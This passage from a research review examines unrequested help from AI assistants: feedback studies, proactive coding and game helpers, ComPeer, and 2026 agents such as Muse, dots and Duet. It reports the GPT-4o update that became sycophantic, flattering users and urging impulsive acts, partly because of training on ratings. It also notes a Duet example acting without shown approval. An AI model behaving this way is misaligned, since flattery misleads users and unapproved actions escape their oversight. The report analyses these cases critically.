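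| Asked for something missing or for confirmation | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Said what was wrong and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Said only that the answer was wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the assistant | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Users rarely praise an assistant, probably because praise does little for them, whereas a complaint may get them a better answer. A company that counted only what users say would hear mostly about failures.

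Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, checked every message after the first in 108 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages. They call all of it implicit because nobody had asked for it, though many users stated their judgement outright. About two thirds of the conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, which inflates the figure. The share was even higher in the rest, which Liu and colleagues chose at random from another collection.

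It isn't always clear what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues interpret "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot wasn't good enough. But the user may have thought of labels only after seeing the plot, in which case the request is just the next step. A language model also had trouble identifying feedback when Don-Yehiya and colleagues had it search for some, and only 58 of the 134 passages it marked were correct.

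Training a model on exchanges that users had praised still gave good results. After training on about 8,400 of them, the model gave answers that GPT-4 preferred to the untrained version's in 78% of comparisons. Training the same model on randomly chosen chats instead gave a figure of 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on any chats at all, and very little from selecting the ones users had praised.

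Liu and colleagues tried to use the content of users' complaints to improve models. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticized answers twice, once given only the original request and once given the complaint as well. They then trained two smaller models on each set of rewrites, using chats from two sources, which gave four comparisons. Including the complaints improved scores in three of the four on a test with 80 short, two-part questions, but lowered them in all four on a test with longer, more detailed requests. They suggest that the training taught models to guess at unstated wishes, which is a mistake when the user has already given clear instructions.

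Training a model on praise alone can also be harmful. Some users thanked a model for doing something it should have refused to do, and such training would encourage it to do the same again.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that researchers had underestimated the value of complaints because of how they graded the results. In the paper's tests, models tried to improve answers that real users had criticized. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and 89% after seeing it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%.

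They then took the cases where only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem, and had a stronger model judge which of the two answers was better. It chose the corrected answer in only 34% of these cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The grader seemed to favour improvements in style and often missed the fault that the user noticed. Liu and colleagues also relied on AI graders, so their results may understate how useful complaints are.

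The new figures rely on another AI model to decide whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed with a human reviewer's only slightly more than chance would explain. The model also judged both answers against the complaint, though only one had been written to address it. The experiment tested whether complaints improve the next answer, but not whether training on them produces a better model.

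In one test, researchers put mistakes into good answers and asked Qwen3-8B to fix them. Without feedback, it fixed 49% of them. It fixed 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. Ana is therefore more likely to get a good answer if she says "for eight people, not six" than if she says "that's wrong".

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also estimated that only 48% of the feedback in real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question. In one case, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. A model should follow that correction in the conversation, and memory software might save it for the next recipe. But if a company trained its model on the correction as if it applied to everyone, people who had never asked for vegan food might start getting vegan recipes.

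### Ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect feedback without anyone having to find it in the conversation, but few people use them, and those who do may not be typical. A company could get more ratings by asking after every answer, as Nass's version of Clippy did, but each question is another interruption. A rating also doesn't show what was good or bad about the answer, since someone who presses thumbs-down may have found it false, too long or unwelcome.

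In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, partly because of such ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by scoring their answers on several criteria, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The combined score determines which answers the model learns to give. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

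OpenAI doesn't say how much the ratings counted, but an invented example shows why their weight matters. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 8 points from the main score and 5 from user ratings, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. The honest answer scores higher if ratings make up 10% of the total (7.7 to 5.4), but the flattering one scores higher if they make up half (7 to 6.5). Training would then teach the model to praise bad plans, even if every rating were sincere.

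OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

The tests before the release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. The rollout finished on 25 April. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. It later said the release was "the wrong call" and that it would give more weight to testers' judgement.

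Better ratings wouldn't remove the conflict between users who want different things. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. One person may want encouragement and another blunt criticism, so they could give the same answer opposite ratings. Memory can let a model store each user's preferences separately, but it can also help the model tell each of them what they want to hear. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

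## Experiments on unrequested help from language models

An assistant that judged people's needs better would need fewer corrections. Office 97's letter rule responded only to a greeting. A language model can use the whole letter to infer who it is for and whether the writer is managing without help. That should make its offers more relevant, but people may still not want them. Lumière estimated what a person was doing separately from whether they wanted help with it, and several recent experiments suggest that language models have improved much more at the first task than at the second.

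### A game helper that commented on every move

In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) added a helper called PEARL to *Parallel*, a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming, where several processes run at once and sometimes have to wait for each other. Players control moving arrows by placing signals and barriers on a board and linking them. PEARL looks up experts' explanations of the player's move and similar boards from people who solved the level, and a language model turns these into advice. Players can ask PEARL questions, and by default it also comments whenever they make a new link, however recently it last commented.

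Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with an older tool, which shows other players' solutions as maps and diagrams but doesn't explain them. At least five minimized PEARL or stopped using it. On average, all ten participants rated PEARL's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7 and the older tool's at 5.0. They rated their frustration at 57 out of 100 with PEARL and 43 with the older tool.

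Four players objected to the interruptions. One complained of getting feedback after every change, "even though you haven't finished your updates". Another said PEARL gave the answer before being asked. Yet both valued its explanations, which dealt with their own board instead of a typical one. For these two, the advice was relevant but came before they needed it.

Most of the players looked for help only after failing several times. One said that someone far from the solution might need a full explanation, but that he had been close and needed only a hint. Every solution requires links, so making one doesn't show that a player is stuck, just as typing "Dear Mom," doesn't show that someone needs help with a letter.

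Three players also found PEARL's replies generic or repetitive. One player read a comment that was presumably relevant when PEARL began writing it, but was about something the player had since removed from the board. Two players felt that unrequested help spoiled the fun, which is a reasonable objection in a puzzle game.

PEARL never tried to judge when people wanted help, so the study doesn't show that language models are bad at this. It does show that knowing a lot about someone's task doesn't make up for ignoring when they want help. The share of people who would object is very uncertain. If four people in a sample of ten object, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from one in eight to three in four. The two tools also differed in much more than timing, so the interruptions may explain only part of the difference in ratings.

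### Programming assistants that wait for a pause

For *Need Help?* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues built a programming assistant that tries to offer help at suitable moments. It uses GPT-4o to read the code in the editor and suggest improvements. When the programmer has done nothing for five seconds, it shows up to three suggestions, provided at least 20 seconds have passed since the last ones. It makes no suggestions while the programmer is typing or looking at an earlier suggestion. If the code produces an error when it runs, the assistant responds immediately. Each suggestion appears as a single line until the programmer opens it.

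The researchers had 65 students write code for 20 minutes with one of three versions of this assistant and for another 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant. They counted how many automatic tests the code passed and asked which assistant each student preferred:

| Version | Gain in tests passed | Preferred it to the ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| Standard, with a preview of each change | 12% | 80% |
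| Faster, with up to five suggestions and a wait of only 5 seconds | 12% | 47% |

The faster version improved the students' code about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of those who tried it preferred it. Users often called it distracting or annoying. They opened more suggestions per task than users of the standard version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although these differences could be due to chance. The faster version lacked some of the instructions that guided the model in the other two versions, so its suggestions may have been worse as well as more frequent.

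Many students in this experiment disliked suggestions that improved their work, whereas students in the Georgia Tech experiment "Be Quiet?" liked suggestions that didn't make them work any faster. A developer who measures only satisfaction or only productivity could therefore overrate or underrate the suggestions.

The gain over the ordinary assistant is limited evidence for unrequested help, because only the new assistant could see the students' code. With the ordinary assistant, students had to copy or describe it. One student preferred the new assistant "because it had more context". An assistant that could read the code but responded only when asked might have done just as well.

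Students explicitly accepted 69 suggestions and rejected six. Five of the rejected suggestions would have made the code more efficient or better organized. They were relevant, but the students didn't need them because the tests checked only whether the code worked. Students most often accepted ideas for new functions and warnings about hidden bugs, 18 of each, and accepted only one explanation of existing code and one pointer to documentation.

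In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) examined how visible a programming assistant should be. Their 18 participants each tried three versions. The first responded only to requests. The second also started conversations and edited the code on its own initiative. The third added a cursor that showed where in the editor the assistant was working, and let people discuss a passage of code next to the code itself.

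People understood the second version's responses faster than the first's, but it disrupted their work and they lost track of what it was doing. The third version reduced both problems. Unlike Clippy's eyes, which may have made people feel watched, its cursor let people watch the assistant. That may have helped, as may the discussions beside the code, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

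Some participants felt they understood their own code less well when the assistant took so much initiative, and they worried about maintaining that code later. A test that ended when the program worked would not detect this kind of harm.

### Tracing the evidence on timing

Chen and colleagues' results with the faster assistant suggest that timing can spoil useful help. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) go further, concluding from earlier research that "timing matters as much as content". In one study they cite, people reportedly accepted the same suggestions three times as often at moments they found appropriate. They also report that timing accounted for 40% of the variation in acceptance.

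They attribute both figures to *ComPeer* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a chat companion built for students under stress, and say the study had 18 users. But it had 24 participants, and neither figure is in the paper's main text. *ComPeer* reports how satisfied people were with messages on different topics, and doesn't compare the same message at different moments.

The summaries of other studies don't match the originals either. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* describes Chen and colleagues' experiment with 65 students as a study of 24 developers, and Pu and colleagues' experiment with 18 participants as 24 interviews. It also credits Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2023), in *Redefining Digital Health Interfaces with Large Language Models*, with a study of 89 patients filling in health forms. Their abstract instead describes a system that lets clinicians consult predictions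 of heart disease risk through a language model.

The threefold figure therefore shouldn't count as evidence. Timing may still matter a great deal. In the South Korean dormitory study, students' willingness to talk to a speaker depended heavily on what they were doing, but the study didn't test whether timing matters more than what the speaker says.

### Learning from refusals and wrong answers

Liu, Karoui and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 32 people answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, such as how a turbocharger works. Electrodes on two fingers measured how well the skin conducted electricity, which changes with sweating and is a sign of mental effort. The program also recorded hesitant mouse movements. It used these signals and the known difficulty of each question to estimate how much the person was struggling.

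If the estimate passed a threshold, a window asked whether the person wanted help. Those who said yes selected the words they didn't understand, and a small language model explained them. The threshold started at 12 and changed after every question. A higher threshold means fewer offers:

| What happened | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Program made no offer | +1 | −4 |
| Person accepted help | −1 | −2 |
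| Person declined help | +4 | +2 |

If someone declines the first offer and answers correctly, the threshold rises to 16. Two more correct answers without an offer raise it to 18, and a wrong answer without an offer then lowers it to 14.

Everyone answered 20 questions with this rule, 20 with the plus and minus signs reversed, and 20 with random changes to the threshold:

| | Normal rule | Random changes | Reversed rule |
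|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of help in 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Right answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |

The abstract reports a 21% improvement in accuracy. This compares the 62% with the 41% that people got right in an opening round, which the researchers used to adjust the program to each person. The version with random changes is a fairer comparison because it offered the same kind of help. Compared with that version, the gain is 7 percentage points, or between one and two more right answers in 20.

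The reversed rule made the program more insistent after someone had declined help and answered correctly, and unsurprisingly, people accepted fewer of its offers. The experiment is good evidence that a program should learn from refusals. It is weaker evidence on how to choose the right moment, because people also accepted about three more explanations per round with the normal rule than with random changes, and may have done better just because they got more help.

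A digital assistant in an office would rarely have the information this rule needs. The program had data on how hard each question was and whether the answer was right, whereas Word has no data on whether a letter will achieve its purpose. The rule also suited a hard quiz. If people get only 41% of answers right without help, each question without an offer lowers the threshold by about two points on average, which helps explain why the program offered help on 14 of the 20 questions.

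Thirty of the 32 participants generally didn't find the offers disruptive, but they had no other work to interrupt. Some accepted help they didn't need. One said he had nothing to lose by being more certain, even when he was already certain of an answer.

Others came to expect the offers and were frustrated when they waited for help that didn't come. A person who has never had an assistant gets on with a hard question, so an assistant's silence may do more harm once people have learned to rely on its offers. In the interviews, 22 participants favoured letting the program take the initiative, while three preferred more control.

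### Whether people can say when they want help

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, tested whether people can tell an assistant in advance when to offer help. Their participants were 50 people who regularly handle e-mail at work. The researchers wrote 16 short scenarios with the help of GPT-5, each describing an e-mail that was urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from an important or less important sender, and routine or unusual.

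Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one for which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. From all 750 choices, the researchers calculated a preference score for each scenario using the Bradley-Terry model, in which

p(A chosen over B) = score of A / (score of A + score of B).

If A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.2, people should choose A over B 75% of the time. The scores rose with the effort of writing a reply, with a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. Their correlation with urgency was about zero, and their correlations with the other two factors were weak and could be due to chance.

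But when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first, and it was also the reason they gave most often. They mentioned it in 20% of their explanations while choosing and 66% of their accounts at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that stressful deadlines are easy to remember, and that "I had a deadline" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to do the work".

If these choices are a good guide, an e-mail assistant should give more weight to how much work a reply requires than to its deadline. Horvitz, by contrast, had expected the action threshold to fall when a person is in a hurry.

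To see how much the difference matters, the researchers used three sets of weights to predict people's choices:

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of e-mail | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Going by what people chose was better than going by what they said, but only by 27 choices out of 750. The weights in the last row also came from the participants' choices in this experiment, which probably makes them look more accurate than they are. The researchers exaggerate when they call the result a "complete preference inversion". People thought urgency and effort both mattered and ranked them almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average, but weights of 40% and 30% turn that near tie into a clear difference.

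The e-mails were also imaginary. Participants had to choose one scenario from each pair, even if they would have written both replies themselves. Their choices therefore show which e-mails they would rather hand over, but not when they would want an assistant to offer help unasked.

Lai and colleagues recommend that assistants learn from which suggestions people accept and how long they hesitate, instead of relying on a settings page. But behaviour can also be misleading. The person in the quiz who accepted help while certain of the answer would have taught such an assistant to keep offering it. Lumière's slider was a compromise because it let people state their preference in response to a real offer.

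### Glasses that look for a need

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for smart glasses that tries to help people all day, wherever they are. This is harder than helping with e-mail, where the assistant at least knows what the person is writing. The glasses might show the time of the next bus as the wearer approaches a stop, or a price comparison while the wearer looks at headphones in a shop.

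ProAgent normally takes only one picture a minute, because the camera uses a lot of power, and relies on location, movement and sound in between. When the person is moving or near a place such as a shop or station, it takes a picture every five seconds. A model that can interpret images then describes the scene and decides whether the person needs help. If so, it can use 20 tools, such as bus timetables and price searches, and write a message.

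The model also receives some of the wearer's preferences. Wearers can state these themselves, such as "I am price-sensitive", and ProAgent infers others from their comments on its messages. It links each inferred preference to a situation, so a person who doesn't want schedule reminders at a particular bus stop can still get them elsewhere. ProAgent chooses which preferences to supply by recognizing objects in the picture and inferring the likely situation, such as shopping or commuting. In the researchers' tests, adding preferences from unrelated situations made the model's decisions worse, much as unrelated memories distort a chat assistant's answers.

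Two further checks can stop a message after the model has decided that help is needed. One compares successive pictures to see whether the person is looking steadily at something or just passing by. This mainly tests for interest, but a steady view is imperfect evidence of it, because a person can face a shelf of headphones while talking to a friend. The other check blocks a message that closely resembles a recent one. It would have stopped some of Clippy's repeated offers, but only those that came close together.

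Such checks are important because ProAgent's model receives a picture every five seconds and so makes 720 decisions an hour. If it wrongly detected a need in 1% of them, the wearer would get about seven unwanted messages an hour without further checks. The Office Assistant's letter rule, by contrast, made a decision only when somebody typed a greeting.

In tests on recorded data, ProAgent predicted the need for help up to 27.7% more accurately than the best earlier systems, with up to 20.5% lower false detection. These comparisons don't directly give the number of unwanted messages per day. In the hypothetical case above, reducing the errors by a fifth would still leave almost six errors an hour.

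In the user study, 17 of the 20 people (85%) were satisfied with ProAgent and willing to use it in daily life. That is encouraging for such a difficult task, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 60%. People who say they are willing to use a new device may also not keep using it for a year.

### Two weeks of unrequested messages

The game players used PEARL for 20 minutes, the students in *Need Help?* used each assistant for 20 minutes, and the quiz took about an hour. These sessions were too short to reveal annoyance that builds up with repetition, as it did with Clippy's letter prompt. The ComPeer study, however, lasted two weeks.

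ComPeer sends messages to students through an ordinary chat app. After each conversation, GPT-4 looks for something worth returning to, such as an exam or an illness, and chooses a time later that day to mention it. Every morning, ComPeer also reviews the previous day's conversations and plans messages about its own invented life as a fellow student. A language model rates the importance of each planned message from 0 to 1, and the system uses that rating as the probability of sending it. A message rated 0.8, such as a question about a failed exam, goes out four times in five, while one rated 0.2, such as a remark about lunch, goes out one time in five.

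An early version sent an average of 6.6 messages a day, which testers found exhausting. In the first week of the study, 12 students received a total of 202 messages, about 2.4 a day each, and rated their satisfaction at 5.2 out of 7. Another 12 used a version that only replied. Stress fell about equally in both groups.

Unlike the other group, students who received the messages increasingly agreed over the week that talking to ComPeer made them feel relieved. But they agreed less and less that it did everything it could to help them. One said he had come to take its care for granted. Another found it "boring and mechanical" that ComPeer wrote to him at seven almost every morning about its plans for the day.

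Several complaints fit the different kinds of unwanted help. ComPeer kept inviting one student to play basketball, which didn't interest him, and told another about its lunch while he was busy with an experiment. Students rated messages about themselves higher (5.6) than messages about ComPeer's life (5.0), though this difference could be due to chance.

In the second week, all 24 students received the messages. Five of those who had started with the quieter version said they used ComPeer more at first and then less, and one of them blamed its repetitive messages. The researchers left it running for a third week without telling anyone to continue, and 16 students used it on at least two days. Most of them apparently found it tolerable, but they were stressed students who had volunteered to talk to a chatbot every day, and other people may have less patience.

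Liu, Zhao and colleagues also found a fault in how ComPeer responded to complaints. If a student ignored a message, ComPeer sent no more for three hours. But its rule for timing messages treated any reply as a sign that the student was available, so a busy student who wrote back to ask for fewer messages could get the next one on schedule, even though GPT-4 could understand the request.

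## Copilot, Muse, Dots and Duet: products that offer help first

ComPeer sent its messages to 24 volunteers, but in autumn 2026 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an agent for the general public. An agent is a program that carries out tasks in other software as well as answering questions. These agents keep working while the user is away and can start conversations. Microsoft had already brought unrequested offers of help back to Office, using much less information about what people needed.

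### Copilot in Word and Windows

Copilot is Microsoft's family of assistants built on large language models. When a subscriber opens a blank document in Word, Copilot invites them to describe what they want to write, and its icon stays beside the text as they work. A blank document is even weaker evidence that someone wants help than "Dear Mom," because it shows only that they may be about to write. But the invitation is easier to ignore than Clippy's letter prompt, since the person can start typing.

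Users often complain that Copilot's buttons are everywhere, including in small programs such as Notepad that people like for their simplicity. Some of the anger is about having to pay for the assistant at all, which better-judged offers of help wouldn't have fixed. In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions and raised the American price by $3 a month. Existing subscribers could avoid the increase by moving to a "Classic" plan without Copilot, but in October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that it had hidden this option from customers. Microsoft apologized the next month and offered refunds.

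To turn Copilot off in Word, a person clears a box marked "Enable Copilot" in the program's options. They have to repeat this in Excel and PowerPoint, and on any other computer they use. In March 2026 Microsoft said it would remove unnecessary Copilot buttons from Windows, starting with Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool. Removing buttons reduces the number of offers but doesn't match the remaining ones any better to what people need.

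### Muse starts from a goal

Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta, as quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026), once a person shares a goal, such as setting up a business or exercising regularly for a year, Muse helps them make a plan and then works on it without further prompting. For example, it can fill in forms on websites or negotiate for the person.

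A user's stated goal is good evidence of what interests them, and Clippy never had such evidence. But that evidence can become outdated. Someone who asked for an exercise plan in September may have lost interest by November, and a reminder to go running would then be irrelevant to them.

Muse needs authorization before it carries out a plan. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes a second agent, Sentinel, that helps make sure Muse does nothing online that the user hasn't approved. Muse also "suggests ideas", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), but Meta doesn't disclose how Muse chooses them.

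### Dots read in the background

OpenAI announced dots on 29 September. Each dot is an agent with its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI presents them as colourful, fuzzy characters that people can name, so the animated helper has returned.

When its owner isn't working with it, a dot reads the connected apps and "looks for ways to help in the background," as OpenAI puts it (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). It uses read-only tools, which let it look at a message or a calendar without changing anything. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) adds that dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations.

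One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. He could hardly have asked for this help, because he had forgotten about the invoice. The invoice probably had nothing to do with what he was working on at the time, so in this report's terms it was necessary but not relevant. Many of the things a background agent finds are like this. Ana's half-marathon reminder was too, and it could wait until the gravy was done.

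OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the announcement that extended dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December, gives a similar example. A dot notices that a TV its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks whether the store matches lower prices, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Few people check the price of a TV after buying it, so most would miss the price drop.

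If an unwanted message about the TV wastes attention worth 50 cents, the action threshold is 0.5 / (300 + 0.5), or about 0.2%. The dot should therefore mention the refund even if the message probably won't help.

The case is much weaker for one of OpenAI's demonstrations. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a dot that notices its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. If a wanted suggestion saves time worth $2 and an unwanted one costs $3 in lost concentration, the suggestion is worth making only if the chance that it is wanted is above 60%. People usually know when they are hungry, and someone still at their desk may have a sandwich beside them or a partner cooking in the next room, neither of which is likely to be in the calendar. In the South Korean dormitories, students who were working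 or studying agreed to talk in only about a fifth of cases.

### Duet's morning brief

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, with a waiting list for American subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. Duet is for professionals and small-business owners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes two kinds of unrequested message: a short morning brief on the most important items in the user's connected apps, and messages sent during the day only when something needs attention.

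Duet checks the connected accounts every few hours, according to *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026). These background checks count towards the usage limits that Duet shares with ordinary Claude chats, so continual checking would use up people's quotas much faster.

The interval between checks affects what Duet can help with. If checks are three hours apart, an e-mail that arrives at a random moment waits an hour and a half on average, and sometimes almost three. That is fine for an unpaid invoice but may be too late for a message saying that a meeting starts in an hour. However, a program that checks only five times a day also has fewer chances to interrupt people with new discoveries.

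Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, shows a sample brief for someone who runs a chain of cafés. A branch in Chicago opens in 26 days, and Duet has built a checklist of 41 items from the last two openings. It reports that 33 are done or on track and that it is watching seven. The remaining item, a health permit with a $640 fee, needs the owner's attention today. The owner can approve the payment or press "Not now".

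Duet also asks before it sends the owner's slides to an investor. But after paying for the permit, it reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November, and the example shows no approval for that request. This fits Anthropic's promise, which is only that Duet waits for the user's permission "when it matters". A separate program, the auto mode classifier, checks Duet's actions and is meant to block steps the user didn't ask for.

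The sample brief illustrates well what a busy person might want, but Anthropic wrote it as an advertisement, so it can't show how often Duet picks the right item out of 41.

### Choosing what deserves a message

None of the three companies discloses how its agent decides that something is worth a message. Anthropic credits Duet's "judgment" and says it built Duet to decide what needs the user's attention and what can wait. OpenAI describes what dots find. Presumably the language models decide based on the user's messages, memories and instructions, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies also use a calculated threshold like Lumière's or, if so, how they chose it.

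They have to be very selective, because most of what an agent reads needs no action. Suppose 200 new e-mails, calendar changes and other items reach a person's apps each day, and four need attention that the person wouldn't otherwise have given them. The agent always finds those four but also raises some of the other 196 by mistake. With the values for asking in the first section, each useful message is worth 7 units and each useless one costs 3:

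| Unimportant items raised by mistake | Useless messages a day | Share of messages that are useful | Net value a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 67% | +22 |
| 2% | 4 | 51% | +16 |
| 5% | 10 | 29% | −1 |

An agent that correctly ignores 95% of the unimportant items would therefore be slightly worse than one that never sent a message. The calculation changes if one of the four messages prevents a disaster, such as a missed tax deadline, but a company could use that possibility to justify almost any number of messages.

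Mistakes do less harm in a morning brief. If skipping a useless line subtracts only half a unit, because the person is already reading the brief, the figure in the last row of the table rises from −1 to +23. The agent can then include doubtful items in the brief and send separate messages only for things that can't wait. Google Now's cards had the same advantage, and so did Lumière's option of saving its advice for the end of a session.

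Sometimes someone other than the agent's owner needs the information. Reynar, whose company sells a competing product, gives the example of a supplier's e-mail with a new renewal date, which also has to reach the people who act on it. An agent that looks only for what its owner needs might correctly decide that the owner can ignore the e-mail, and the colleague who handles renewals would never hear about the new date.

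### Permission to act is a separate question

Much of what the companies say about control concerns the actions their assistants take. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Keverenge reports that these rules can block particular actions or require approval for them, and that the user must always do some sensitive jobs, such as changing a password. To control actions, Muse has Sentinel and Duet has its classifier.

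These safeguards matter a lot when an agent can spend money. They do much less to prevent unwanted suggestions, because a dot can suggest dinner every evening without doing anything unauthorized. The read-only limit on background research stops the dot from changing files on a wrong guess, but the dot can still tell its owner about the guess.

People who want fewer or different suggestions mostly have to tell the agent. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about its owner and learns how they like to work. The owner can give feedback, redirect the dot or pause it at any time. Pausing reliably stops unwanted messages, but it also stops useful ones. Feedback is more precise but, like other corrections, may not last.

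Duet's "Not now" button is ambiguous. The café owner who presses it may want to pay the fee after lunch, may have already paid it on the county's website, or may have decided to postpone the opening. Duet should raise the permit again only in the first case. The button is quick to press, but a typed reply such as "already paid" would give Duet the reason.

Tuning the agent also takes effort. If an unwanted message wastes 20 seconds and an instruction to prevent such messages takes two minutes to write, the instruction saves time only after it has prevented six of them. Writing one is worthwhile for a nightly dinner suggestion but not for a dozen different messages that each come up once. People who get many of these one-off messages will probably switch the agent off.

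### The blank box

A chat assistant gives users an empty box and can do nearly anything that can be done in text. This most benefits people who already know what to ask for. Shao explains that Duet is meant to spare users some of the effort of deciding what to ask for by checking for things such as unpaid invoices and drafting reminders without waiting for a prompt.

Even before chat assistants, people didn't always know what their software could do. Office customers requested features that Office already had, and half of Luger and Sellen's interviewees didn't know what their voice assistant could do. An example from a person's own work may teach them more than a list of features, because it shows what the agent can do and why they might want it. Karo (2026) similarly says in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners Since ChatGPT* that dots make agents feel easy to people who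 have never used one.

But the blank box mainly justifies unprompted offers while people are still learning what the agent can do. Once they know it can chase invoices, they can ask it to chase all of them. Further offers need another justification, and the best one is that people forget things or have no way of noticing them. That justifies offering help with the unsent invoice and the cheaper TV, but not with dinner, and not Copilot's invitation to draft a document for someone who has repeatedly declined it.

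Karo also worries that dots hide their reasoning, which might hinder learning. A beginner whose dot silently repairs a spreadsheet may be no better at finding the next mistake. Some participants in Pu and colleagues' experiment had a similar worry because they understood code less well after an assistant had worked on it.

The other main objection is intrusion on privacy. An agent has to read all 200 messages to find the one that matters, and a person can't easily know in advance what it will come across. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that some experts have privacy concerns about Muse's features. Better judgement doesn't remove this objection, because an agent might have to read even more to learn enough about its owner that it never sends a useless message.

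### What reviewers and users have found

The most favourable account of unrequested messages is *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). Ortiz, a journalist, calls herself one of the biggest sceptics about agents, since she had rarely found a helpful use for one. She set up a dot on her phone almost by accident, and without further instructions it began sending her notifications that "honestly amazed" her.

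This supports the argument about the blank box, because Ortiz hadn't known what to ask an agent to do and the dot found something anyway. But she doesn't describe the notifications in the article or mention how many useless ones she also received.

Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, tested Muse for a few days and found very little learning curve. That is encouraging about setup, but a few days is too short to tell whether Muse's suggestions become tiresome, as happened with Clippy's offer to help write a letter, which was fine the first time.

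Meta has published the largest usage figures. According to Shao, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that about a quarter use it on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million people a day, a strong start for a new product.

The daily figure doesn't show how many people kept using Muse. It would be the same if a quarter of the people who set up Muse used it every day and the rest had given up, or if all of them used it about one day in four. To distinguish these cases, Meta would have to report how many of the people who set up Muse in its first week were still using it in the sixth.

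The figure also does not separate help that people request from help that Muse offers first. A person who asks Muse to book a flight counts as a user that day, and a person who opens an unwanted suggestion only to dismiss it may count too. Without the share of suggestions that people accept, reject or ignore, the figures are weak evidence of whether people like Muse to offer help first.

### When engagement and benefit differ

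Companies have reasons to want people to use their agents often. Shao points out that personal assistants could become the first place people turn when they need something done, and that without one Anthropic might lose those daily interactions to its competitors. OpenAI didn't count the use of dots towards eligible subscribers' allowances in the product's first month. It is now giving enterprise customers free access for a limited time, and Ortiz writes that it hopes they too will "become hooked".

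A leaked memo about Scout, a Microsoft assistant, reportedly talked of making people "addicted" to it. That word doesn't establish how Scout chooses its messages, and people who build software often call a product addictive as praise. Either way, it describes how often people come back, which can rise while the help gets worse.

Suppose three agents look after the same person's bills:

| Agent | Messages opened a day | Minutes spent on them | Minutes saved | Net benefit |
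|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the bills under a standing instruction | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
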